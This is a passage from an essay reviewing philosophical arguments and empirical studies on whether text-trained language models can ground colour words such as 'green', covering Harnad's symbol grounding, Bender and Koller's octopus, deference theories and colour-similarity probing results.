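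Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest that people learn the words in these sets early because they learn them through the senses. The evidence for this is weak. The differences between the groups are small, and children may learn core words early just because they hear them often. The core is also less concrete than the satellites, whereas one might expect words learned through the senses to be especially concrete. In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) converted the definitions in eight dictionaries into diagrams of meaning, then pared the dictionaries down. As they removed more, the remaining concepts tended to be ones people learn younger, but also more abstract. When they used the plain words instead, neither trend was obvious.

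The method also works only if a definition gives readers everything they need to learn a word, and definitions of colour words don't. In the toy dictionary, "grass" and "leaf" are a sufficient set, and the robot can recognise both by touch. It still can't learn "green" from the definition "like grass", because it can't tell which likeness is meant. It might decide that green things are thin and bend easily. Someone who had seen grass would at least have its colour among the qualities to choose from. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues make an exception for such cases, saying that people have to see ochre to know what "ochre" refers to. Their 373 words are therefore enough only for a reader who has already used the relevant senses.

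### Whether the pattern gives the words away

Harnad assumed that a learner who starts with no grounded words can never tell what any word stands for. But the links between words in a dictionary form a pattern, and if that pattern were distinctive enough, perhaps only one way of matching words to things would fit it.

The six strongest hues on a computer screen can be arranged in a circle: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. Suppose a Chinese book gives the number of steps between every pair of colour words, and the learner knows which six colours the words cover but not which word names which colour. There are 720 ways to match the words to the colours. The distances rule out all but twelve, because the circle can be turned to any of six positions and read in either direction. Each word is matched with every colour somewhere among those twelve, so any of the words could still mean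 green. This is an example of the *permutation problem*, which arises because the members of a symmetrical pattern can be swapped around without contradicting any statement about how they are related.

The usual reply is that real colours are not symmetrical. On the 0-to-100 CIELab lightness scale, the screen's yellow is 97, cyan 91, green 88, magenta 60, red 53 and blue 32. Suppose the dictionary also ranks its six colour words from lightest to darkest. The first word must mean yellow, which leaves two matchings of words to colours, one of which swaps red with green and cyan with magenta. Only the correct matching fits the ranking, because green is lighter than red.

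That matching assumed that the learner knew which end of the ranking was light, which made the task a little too easy. If "light" and "dark" are also unknown words, another matching fits the ranking perfectly. It swaps every colour with its opposite on the circle, and light with dark, like a photographic negative. To exclude it, the learner needs the sizes of the gaps between colours in the ranking. Yellow, at one end, is 6 points from its neighbour, while blue, at the other, is 21 points from its neighbour, and the negative would reverse these gaps.

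The full range of colours is lopsided in other ways too. Harnad himself mentions in *Language writ large* (2025) that two wavelengths on either side of the blue-green boundary look more different than two equally far apart within green, whatever language the viewer speaks. With enough such detail, plausibly few or no wrong matchings would fit. (How much of this structure language models pick up from text is a separate, empirical question.) *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) builds a general answer to Harnad on this idea. It proposes that a language model's words have their meanings because the ways words occur together are related to the ways objects and properties occur together in the world.

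This is a good answer to the permutation problem, but it helps the learner less than it seems to. The learner in the example knew from the start that the six words were names for six colours. Without that knowledge, six rows of numbers in a spreadsheet would match the pattern just as well as the colours do. The book presumably includes other links, such as that people see colours and that lettuces are green. These narrow the possibilities, but "see" and "lettuce" are also words the learner has to match. Even a unique match helps with sorting only if the learner has both the words and the colours. A sighted codebreaker could work out which Chinese word meant green and then pick out the green blocks. The robot has only the words, so it would still be guessing.

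Even if the patterns in a text don't show what its words refer to, they can make this easy to learn with a little outside help. Suppose a modern reader has an encyclopaedia in a forgotten script and a book of random characters of the same length. The reader can't learn anything about the world from either book alone. But a short bilingual inscription might be enough to decipher the encyclopaedia, because its author was describing a world that the reader also knows. No short key could make the random book describe that world, because the key itself would have to contain all the facts.

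For the circle of six hues, the key is two words long. A learner who is told which words mean green and blue can work out the rest from the distances. Yellow and blue wouldn't be enough, because they are opposite each other and both stay in place when red and green swap. For the Cambridge dictionary, the key might be a translation of 373 words. In both cases, the learner must already have grounded the words of their own language. Telling the robot that the Chinese word "lǜ" means "green" only gives it two words for the same unknown colour.

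### Talking like a person and acting like one

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if people couldn't tell it from a person in written conversation. Harnad calls this test T2. His stricter test, T3, also requires the machine to deal with the physical world as a person would, recognising and handling the things it talks about. In his 1990 paper, Harnad called T3 the Total Turing Test and argued that any machine that passed it would be grounded.

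He also thinks Searle's argument doesn't apply to T3. Searle could carry out any program that passes T2, since a program is the same whoever runs it, and could report that he understood no Chinese. But he couldn't become a T3 robot by following instructions, because the robot's sensors and limbs aren't part of a program.

Harnad's *Language writ large*, written as a conversation with GPT-4, applies the distinction to chatbots. He treats GPT-4 as having words but no senses, and so no direct grounding. He argues that it can't have indirect grounding either, because a definition can ground a new word only for someone who has already grounded the words in the definition. GPT-4 can explain "zebra" to a person who knows horses and stripes, but so can a dictionary, and in both cases the reader supplies the grounding. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, grounded enough words through her remaining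 senses to learn language, and Harnad says she could have learned the rest by chatting with GPT-4, though GPT-4 could not have done the same by chatting with her.

On this view the farm robot is much better off than a text-only chatbot. The robot would fail T3 as Harnad describes it, since it can't sort the blocks, but a blind person couldn't sort them by colour either. The failure counts against the robot's grasp of "green", and perhaps of other colour words, but not of "lettuce". Harnad's argument against systems without senses doesn't settle the case of a model trained on images as well as text.

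Harnad says he is surprised by how well GPT-4 does. In 1990 he had cited the blunders of AI programs as symptoms of missing grounding. A program could describe a scene sensibly, for example, but get wrong whether a phone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He argued that adding more rules would only connect symbols to more symbols. Language models now make such mistakes far less often, so a system without grounding can evidently converse better than his 1990 paper suggested. That removes one piece of his evidence but doesn't affect his argument about definitions. He tentatively suggests that across an enormous body of text, the patterns among sentences come to resemble what the sentences are about, and that this resemblance guides the model's output. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* proposes that a similar resemblance gives words their meanings, whereas Harnad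 thinks it only helps to hide that the words have no meaning for the model.

Much of this disagreement is about what grounding is. Harnad treats it as a capacity to pick things out, which is close to recognition, and nobody disputes that a system without senses can't recognise a green block. But a chatbot might still refer to green by deferring to the people who wrote its training text, as Putnam did with elms. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a position between recognition and reference, arguing that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because people supply whatever grounding the models' words have. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) separates several kinds of grounding, including referential and sensorimotor grounding, so a model might have one without the other. Philosophers who identify meaning with conceptual role can go further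 and deny that a word needs any link to the senses.

In his 2002 paper, Harnad says that a thought means something only if it is grounded and it also feels like something to think it. A robot that passed T3 could name, sort and discuss green things for a lifetime, but Harnad thinks only the robot could know whether it felt anything while doing so.

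## An octopus that learns language from overheard messages

A dictionary shows little of how people use words. Language models learn from conversations, stories and instructions, mostly by predicting what comes next in a text. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU stands for natural language understanding) that such training could never teach a system what words mean. They made their case with a story about an octopus.

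Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns. In time it can predict accurately how B will answer each of A's messages. It also notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts. Still, if someone put a coconut and a mango in front of it, it couldn't tell which was the coconut.

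The octopus feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. A may not notice while she is just chatting about her day. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages, so it sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't help, and the bear kills A before she can discover the deception.

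### The argument behind the story

Bender and Koller define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define *meaning* as the relation between form and *communicative intent*, which is whatever a speaker wants to convey or get done. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to evoke. In their account, understanding an expression means working out i from e.

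A system that learns only from form gets expressions but never the intents behind them, so it can't learn the relation between the two, however much text it's trained on. Bender and Koller say it also can't learn a phrase's conventional meaning, which stays constant across its uses, because that too links language to something outside it.

Bender and Koller add two simpler cases. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on many photographs without captions, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are unfair, but they think the unfairness proves their point, because the training left out exactly what the tests require.

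The photographs make a good test for "green". Such a model could have processed thousands of pictures of lettuces and thousands of sentences about them, without being shown which go together. But it might match the two by their patterns, like the sighted codebreaker with a Chinese book. Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, in which models learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each. They concede that very accurate translation of this kind would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless translation doesn't require understanding.

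*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls Bender and Koller's proof convincing on some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not on others. It also criticizes later papers for citing the proof as if it had identified a flaw in current models that better training might fix. Bender and Koller actually claimed that no amount of training on form could teach a model meaning.

### What happened to the predictions

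Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, A's request for help with the bear. The model's output was "You're not going to get away with this!" When they rephrased the request as a story about a survivalist, the survivalist's advice included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals". Four of its five completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other was a line of dialogue with no number in it. They argued that no pure language model could solve this problem.

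These predictions turned out to be wrong. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) already cited models that solved complex quantitative problems. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) noted that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Training on images doesn't explain the improvement. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) reports that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on tests such as law school exams as the version that also took images.

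Chatbots now learn from people's ratings of their answers as well as from predicting text, and Bender and Koller allowed that training on more than form might teach some meaning. A defender could point this out, but the prediction about arithmetic would still be wrong, because models could add three and five before such ratings became common.

The bear attack was a poor test. A has the sticks and can see and handle them, so the octopus only has to send good advice, which it could compose from what other people have written about bears and sticks. A can connect the words with the things herself, which Bender and Koller thought the octopus would need to do. Language models also evidently generalise to questions that were not in their training data, which counts against Bender and Koller's claim that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up the pretence.

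Bender and Koller are still right that the octopus couldn't pick out the coconut, just as the farmer's robot can't pick out the green blocks. Whether this failure of recognition is also a failure to grasp meaning depends on how meaning is defined, and most of the replies to Bender and Koller dispute their definition.

### What a text full of true statements can reveal

Bender and Koller discuss a possible gap in their argument that others had pointed out to them. Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, in which a programmer asserts that a piece of code produces a certain result. Programmers generally write tests that they expect to pass, so the text contains clues about what the code does. Ordinary writing contains similar clues. The sentence "peas are the same colour as lettuces" probably appears more often than it would if it were false.

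Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from such assertions. They gave it more help than any real text would. The learner can find out whether any two expressions have the same value in any context it chooses. It then has to store a representation of each expression. A program that can't ask any more questions must be able to use these representations to tell whether two expressions are equal in any given context. Merrill and colleagues call this *emulation*.

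They proved that emulation is possible if the language is *strongly transparent*, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Their method is to put all expressions in a fixed order. For each one, the learner goes down the list until it reaches the first expression with the same value, and stores that expression's number. Here is how this works with four descriptions of colours:

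| Number | Expression | First expression with the same value | Number stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | the colour of carrots | the colour of carrots | 1 |
| 2 | the colour of lettuces | the colour of lettuces | 2 |
| 3 | the colour of peas | the colour of lettuces | 2 |
| 4 | the colour of pumpkins | the colour of carrots | 1 |

The search always ends, because in the worst case the learner reaches the expression it started with. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value, so the learner knows that peas match lettuces. But it would store the same four numbers if peas and lettuces were orange and the other two were green. It has learned which expressions have the same value, but nothing about what they stand for. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is a link to things in the world, a system without grounding can't learn it. They were testing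 the further claim that such a system can't even emulate understanding.

Emulation can be impossible in other languages. Suppose the farmer calls a crate "light" if it holds fewer than some number of lettuces, but never says what the number is. There may be no limit, in which case every crate is light. The sentence "this crate is light" is true of some crates and perhaps false of others, so the language isn't strongly transparent.

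The learner asks about crates of 10, 500 and 10,000 lettuces, and the sentence is true each time. It eventually has to stop asking and store something. But a limit of 10,001 would have produced the same answers as no limit at all, so the learner stores the same thing in either case, and in one of them it will be wrong about a crate of 10,001. More questions would only move the mistake to a bigger crate. Merrill and colleagues' proof uses short computer programs that compare a number with a hidden constant, but the reasoning is the same.

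This result holds only if the learner must be right about every possible crate. If no crate held more than a million lettuces, the learner could find the limit in about twenty questions by halving the range each time. A learner who could see the crates would face the same difficulty, since it could inspect only finitely many of them. The difficulty therefore comes from having finite evidence about infinitely many possibilities, as in Gold's theorems about grammar, and has little to do with lacking senses.

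Merrill and colleagues say they haven't proved anything about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder to emulate than code. A follow-up, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), shows that natural language isn't strongly transparent. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both name Venus, but someone can believe that the morning star is a planet without believing that the evening star is one. So the positive theorem doesn't guarantee that a model can emulate English, though a weaker condition than strong transparency might be enough.

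### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus couldn't find a coconut, but they deny that this makes its words meaningless, because plenty of meaningful expressions have nothing to refer to. Nobody can point to a perpetual motion machine or an aphid-sized accordion. Even for a postage stamp, appearance matters little. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps bigger than a house, and they would still be stamps because people paid for them to get their letters delivered. On this view, "postage stamp" gets its meaning mainly from its links with concepts such as payment, letters and delivery, so a model that has picked up those links from text already has an important part of the meaning.

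Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal conceptual roles because people's concepts shaped the text, much as the moon's motion can reveal gravity because gravity causes it. Researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out what it has learned, because knowing that it trained only on text isn't enough to tell them.

The examples make it harder to insist that a learner must have encountered the things its words refer to. They don't quite refute Bender and Koller, who define meaning in terms of communicative intent and allow for intents about bank accounts or imaginary worlds.

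But "green" is close to the worst word for this reply. A stamp can look like almost anything, while whether a thing is green depends almost entirely on how it looks. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this by treating reference as an optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others, and by listing physical appearance among the things the octopus is missing. So their reply supports crediting the farmer's robot with verbal competence, and counting that competence as real knowledge of part of the meaning of "green". It doesn't show that the robot could recognize green things or know what green looks like.

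It doesn't clearly give the robot reference either. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that many different networks of concepts could be consistent, and that consistency alone doesn't determine which of them is about the actual world.

### Borrowing reference from people who can see

The history of the words might be the missing link to the world. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask readers to imagine ants that crawl through sand and happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything about anyone. But suppose Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads the same sentence in a very short article and texts it to a friend. He has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this.

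Luke has never met Peano, and the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he got it from people whose use of it traces back to Peano. Putnam's "elm" and "beech" work similarly. A language model trained on the article might produce the sentence too. If reference required experience of Peano, the model's word would fail to refer, like the ants', but so would Luke's. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model receives strings people have already used to refer to things, rather than bare form, and that its own words may inherit that reference.

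This depends on whether the model belongs to the community of people who use the word. One reason to doubt that it does is that a speaker may have to intend to use a word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this intention can't be very demanding, since young children refer to things without having a theory of reference. But they leave open whether a language model has even a minimal intention to do so.

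They end by imagining Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages he composes with his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most people would probably accept that he was referring to Peano.

The case that the octopus's words refer to things may also be stronger than Bender and Koller suggest. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) points out that an animal that joins a conversation because it is lonely must already have some idea of what communication is. The case is stronger for the farmer's robot, which asks about vegetables in order to use "green" as the farmer does, and knows that green is a colour. If anyone can refer to something by deferring to how others use a word, then the robot's word "green" refers to green.

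Chalmers thinks Tyler Burge's work also makes a plausible case that people can acquire any concept, even "two", by deferring to others. But they may understand little of the concept, as Luke does, and deference doesn't enable the robot to recognize green or know what it looks like. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that Bender and Koller's main claim was about learning the link between words and the world. Through deference, a word can have that link even if its user hasn't learned what the word refers to.

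### Training that connects words to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what could make a model's internal states, and not only its words, refer to things. They argue that connecting a word to a sensory image isn't enough, because that only links one internal state to another and doesn't explain why the image is about the world. They draw on philosophical theories of mental representation to look for two conditions for this kind of reference.

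One condition for a state to be about a thing is that it carries information about that thing. Smoke carries information about fire, and certain cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges. A language model's states can carry information about lettuces because people who saw lettuces wrote about them. This connection is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though their connection to it is also indirect.

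The other condition is a history of selection or learning that gives the state a function, so that it can be wrong. A cell that evolved to detect edges is wrong if it fires when there is no edge, but smoke from a concert smoke machine isn't wrong about fire, because smoke has no function of indicating fire. Predicting the next word seems to give a model only a linguistic function. But developers often train it further with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rank its answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if people rank answers partly by truth, the model acquires the function of describing the world correctly.

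To show that senses aren't what matters for reference, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do from birth. A network trains on the recordings by predicting the next few seconds. It would connect the word "green" with the sight of lettuces, and could presumably sort the farmer's blocks if given a recording of them. Yet, like a language model, it would only be predicting what comes next in a record of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that a body isn't necessary either.

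The feedback is the weak point, because the people ranking answers can reward only what they believe is true. This makes it unclear whether the model's function is to match the facts or the rankers' beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have the function of getting something right even if it often fails, but this doesn't show which function the model has.

When the farmer's robot guesses that rocket is red, the farmer corrects it, and it revises its guesses about other salad leaves. Its internal state for "green" plausibly comes to have the function of tracking green things. The octopus, by contrast, only listened until it cut the cable. On this account, then, the robot's words would refer to things without depending on someone else to interpret them. The account wouldn't help the robot with the blocks, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that this kind of reference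 amounts to understanding.

### Whether borrowed grounding counts

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* reaches the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. It compares two ways of getting from a question to a claim about the world. In the first, a person interprets what others have written and can also go and look. In the second, someone types a question into a model, which produces text that a person reads as a claim. The model never looks at anything. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", which is a pattern in descriptions of the world, and the pattern is useful because the writers had already connected their words with Paris. The paper therefore says that models *circumvent* the grounding problem, and calls their dependence on people "epistemic parasitism".

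The paper also gives a test for when the parasite does well. An answer is sound if every claim a reader could take from it is one a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable texts. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it told a customer about a refund policy that didn't exist.

The paper grants that some of a model's internal states may keep track of things in the world, but only through people. Most people also know about uranium only through other people, and they can still refer to it, so this can't be enough to show that the model can't refer to things. Harnad's idea of indirect grounding suggests a better reason, since people who read about uranium have already grounded many of the other words they read. The robot has grounded some words too, but none for colours. The paper's own standard is stricter, because it says that even a model with a camera only processes image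 files. If that rules out grounding, the objection is no longer about learning from text, and someone could make the same objection about the signals that a retina sends to the brain.

According to the circumvention argument, the robot has only verbal competence, and everything else belongs to the farmer. Defenders of deference agree that the robot's word is linked to green things through the farmer, but they think the link is the robot's as well.

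### Whether thought needs senses at all

Some critics object more broadly that language models can't think, because thought requires senses. Medieval philosophers disagreed about whether it does. Thomas Aquinas held that everything in the intellect was previously in the senses, though he made an exception for angels. Avicenna imagined a man created floating in space, seeing nothing and with his limbs spread so that they didn't touch, and thought the man would still know that he existed.

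Chalmers takes this further by imagining a *pure thinker* that has never had any senses or even mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. He argues that since we can conceive of such a thinker, it is possible unless something shows otherwise, such as a discovery that all thinking consists of some process that needs senses. He sees no good evidence of this. The concept "two" probably has no sensory component, though "red" may have one.

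Chalmers then adds the ability to read and write. This *pure thinker/talker* could learn about Barack Obama from text and think about him, because other people's use of the name leads back to Obama. But Chalmers says it couldn't fully master "red". It would partly grasp the word by deferring to other speakers, and perhaps through the mathematical structure of colours. On this view, a robot without a camera could use the word "green" competently and refer to green, but would lack the full concept, which requires colour experience. Chalmers doubts that processing image files is enough for experience, so adding a camera might not provide it.

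Chalmers calls his case a brisk overview, and people who distrust arguments from what we can conceive will not accept it. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought. As he acknowledges, it doesn't show that training on text produces thought. It also doesn't address Bender and Koller's complaint about the octopus, which is that it doesn't know what "coconut" means, even though it thinks very well and has senses of its own.

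### Turning the question on people

In his comic dialogue *Meaningful*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander asks whether people are any better grounded than machines. Two children read a sentence by an AI about boys splashing each other with water. One is impressed that the AI understands water. The other says the AI knows only how words relate to each other, not what water looks like or how it feels to be wet.

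Two chemists overhear them. One remarks that the children don't understand water either, since they know only how certain sights, feelings and tastes go together, and nothing about hydrogen and oxygen. The other wonders whether chemists do any better, given that there may be deeper levels of physics below theirs. Two angels then look down on the chemists in the same way. At the end God, alone in heaven, admires the pretty patterns that a cellular automaton is making. (A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to simple rules.)

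One commenter proposed that a computer knows what a word means if it can do something non-linguistic that fits the word, such as picking out a picture from a description. Alexander replied that he wrote the story to argue against this sort of view. He accepts that people can match words with sights, and sights with chemistry, but denies that any of these is the "Real Thing" in which the others have to be grounded.

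This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that seeing a lettuce reveals the true nature of green, but a test of recognition doesn't need that assumption. The child can fetch a glass of water when asked and can sort the farmer's blocks. The robot can't sort them, regardless of what the angels think of the child. Another commenter defended the children's distinction differently, saying that GPT-2 couldn't learn to add from a book without worked examples because it didn't treat texts as being about anything. That argument is weaker now that language models follow written instructions.

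The example of water also makes the regress look more natural than it would for "green". Green things don't share a hidden ingredient the way samples of water do, so a physicist who measured the light from every lettuce on the farm wouldn't find a truer green than the one the child sees.

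## What text-only language models know about colour

The octopus story is about what a system could learn from text in principle. Since 2021, researchers have tested what language models actually learn about colour. Colour suits these tests because vision scientists have measured how similar different colours look to people, so researchers can compare a model's pattern of similarities with the human one. A model trained only on text can't have learned any of that pattern by seeing colours.

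### Comparing patterns of similarity

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which researchers can't compare directly with a person's idea of green. Instead, they compare the relationships between colours. They measure how far apart the model's numbers are for every pair of colours, such as "red" and "orange", and check whether the pairs that look alike to people are also close together in the model. Neuroscientists were the first to use this method, called *representational similarity analysis*.

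Three colours are enough to show how it works. Suppose people and a model each give the difference between every pair on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Pair | People | Rank | Model | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red–orange | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| orange–green | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| red–green | 0.9 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |

Red and orange are the most similar pair in both rankings, but the most different pair is not the same. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely two rankings match, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, then ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Here the differences are 0, 1 and −1, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

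Some studies use Kendall's τ instead, which counts agreements about order. People and the model agree about two of the three comparisons and disagree about one, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The same data often give a lower τ than ρ, so a τ of 0.3 in one study isn't necessarily worse than a ρ of 0.5 in another.

A correlation of 0.5 from three colours is very little evidence, because half of the six possible arrangements of the model's colour names would score 0.5 or better. But 18 colours make 153 pairs, so even a weak correlation can be unlikely to arise by chance.

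### Early evidence that text contains a colour map

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested 18 common English colour words in three text-only models of the time. For the human data, they used a survey in which 51 Americans named each of 330 colour chips. To place "green" in colour space, they averaged the CIELAB positions of all the chips that people called "green". To represent the word in each model, they recorded the numbers inside the model as it processed sentences containing the word.

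The match was loose but better than chance. BERT, the best known of the three, reached a τ of 0.26 at its best layer (layers are the successive stages in which a model processes text). This means BERT and CIELAB agreed about 63% of the time on which of two pairs of colours was more similar, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the colours removed the effect. A much simpler program that learns from which words occur near each other scored 0.23, so a good part of the map seems to be learnable from those simple word patterns.

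Abdou and colleagues also looked for a formula to convert a model's numbers into CIELAB coordinates. On chips not used to fit it, the formula explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation in colour than the same procedure did with shuffled chips. It did worse than average on chips that people mostly called green or blue. In both tests, the models generally placed warm colours better than cool ones. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", also matched less well, presumably because such phrases contain little information about how anything looks. "Green" has many such uses, including "green energy" and "green with envy".

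The researchers fitted that formula using chips that people had already named. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) argues that an interpretation supplied by the tester is part of the measuring instrument and should not count as the system's own. So the formula shows that BERT's numbers contain information about colour, but not that BERT could use this information to connect "green" with a chip.

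Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a language model could connect colour codes to colour names. They used 367 named colours, each with an RGB code that gives the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen should produce. Each prompt listed some codes with their names, such as (255, 0, 0) for red, and ended with a code for the model to name. In the main test, the examples were the primary and secondary colours plus various reds, and the model had to name other colours, such as navy blue.

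Tables of colour codes are common on the web, so a model could pass the test by remembering them. To prevent this, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a wrong code but kept the distances between colours the same. A model that knows how colours relate could still work out new codes from the ones it was given, just as a walker told which way is north can work out which way is south, even if the directions are wrong. In a third version, they scrambled the names completely.

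| Model | True codes | Rotated codes | Scrambled codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 did almost as well with rotated colour codes as with true ones, so it was not just reproducing a memorised table. It seems to have learned from text roughly how the colours are arranged, and to have used a few examples to work out how that arrangement was oriented, much as a bilingual inscription can help someone decipher a forgotten script. But its score of 21% was low, even with generous marking that counted "red" as a correct answer for "deep tuscan red".

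### What people don't bother to write

A model that knows how colours are related still has to learn which things have which colours, and it learns this from what people write. People seldom write down the obvious, a tendency called *reporting bias*. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual.

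The more predictable an object's colour is, the less often people state it. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect. The researchers asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 everyday objects comes in each of eleven colours, and sorted the objects into those with one typical colour (such as carrots), those with several (apples) and those that can be any colour (shirts). In a collection of books, a colour word accompanied about 6% of mentions of the first group, 10% of the second and 20% of the third.

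Text-only models picked up reporting bias from their training text. Even with the most favourable wording for each object, the best version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, chose the right colour for only 43% of objects with one typical colour, compared with 40% for GPT-2 and 9% for guessing. The models' answers also matched the colour frequencies in text more closely than they matched people's judgments. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, also showed reporting bias, but less of it.

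All the text-only models in this study were tiny by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The bias need not be permanent either. Books that mention green bananas also say that bananas turn yellow as they ripen, and a model that combines such statements can correct for the missing ones. The farmer's robot can fill these gaps more easily by asking questions.

### Matching colours without their names

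Chatbots let researchers ask a model for its judgments directly. For *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave three OpenAI models pairs of colours as hex codes and asked how similar the two colours were. A hex code is an RGB code in a different notation, in which pure green is #00FF00. GPT-4's ratings of 14 colours correlated with people's at 0.89, and the earlier models' correlations were all above 0.6. When the researchers used the ratings to place similar colours near each other on a map, the colours formed the familiar colour wheel.

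GPT-4 was less reliable about where one colour ends and the next begins. Marjieh and colleagues asked it to pick one of 15 names for each of 330 colours. It chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 of them, while people did so for only 15. Its naming changed with the language of the question, in roughly the right way. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 used both when asked in Russian, although it applied the word for light blue too widely.

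A high correlation can hide mistakes like these, because a model can get one by putting reds near reds and greens near greens, even if it muddles the individual shades. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*. The computer is given two tables of distances between colours, without labels, and must find the best way to match them up.

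The three-colour example shows how much harder this is. There are six ways to match people's three colours with the model's. We can score each by adding up the squared differences between the human distances and the corresponding model distances, so a lower score is better. The correct matching scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. Swapping red and orange scores 0.01 + 0 + 0 = 0.01, and the other four matchings score 0.61 or more. So with a correlation of 0.5 between the two tables, the best-scoring matching gets one of the three colours right.

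Kawakita and colleagues used similarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. There are too many possible matchings to try them all, so an algorithm searched for the best one from 500 starting points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the similarity of the same colours from their hex codes. The researchers also calculated distances between the colours in RGB and CIELAB, to see whether a simple formula would do as well.

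| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched, out of 93 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| CIELAB formula | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5 |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7 |

The correlations for GPT-4 and the CIELAB formula are close, but GPT-4 matched 85 colours and the formula matched four. Chance would give one match.

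The permutation problem is the worry that a pattern of relationships might fit the colours in several different ways. GPT-4's judgments about 93 colours were detailed and asymmetrical enough that the best fit was nearly always the right one, but OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on images. GPT-3.5, the better test of what text can teach, matched only 11 colours correctly, though most of its mistakes paired a colour with a similar one. Xie and Alanwar describe other research with a comparable result, in which models' word representations recovered the boundaries of human categories but lost fine distinctions that people make.

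### Newer models that have only read

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined five text-only models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Like Abdou and colleagues, they compared the models' internal numbers with CIELAB, but they used whole descriptions, such as "dark green" and "dull teal", and tracked the match from layer to layer. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, compares two complete patterns of similarity. It equals 1 for identical patterns and was near zero when they shuffled the colours.

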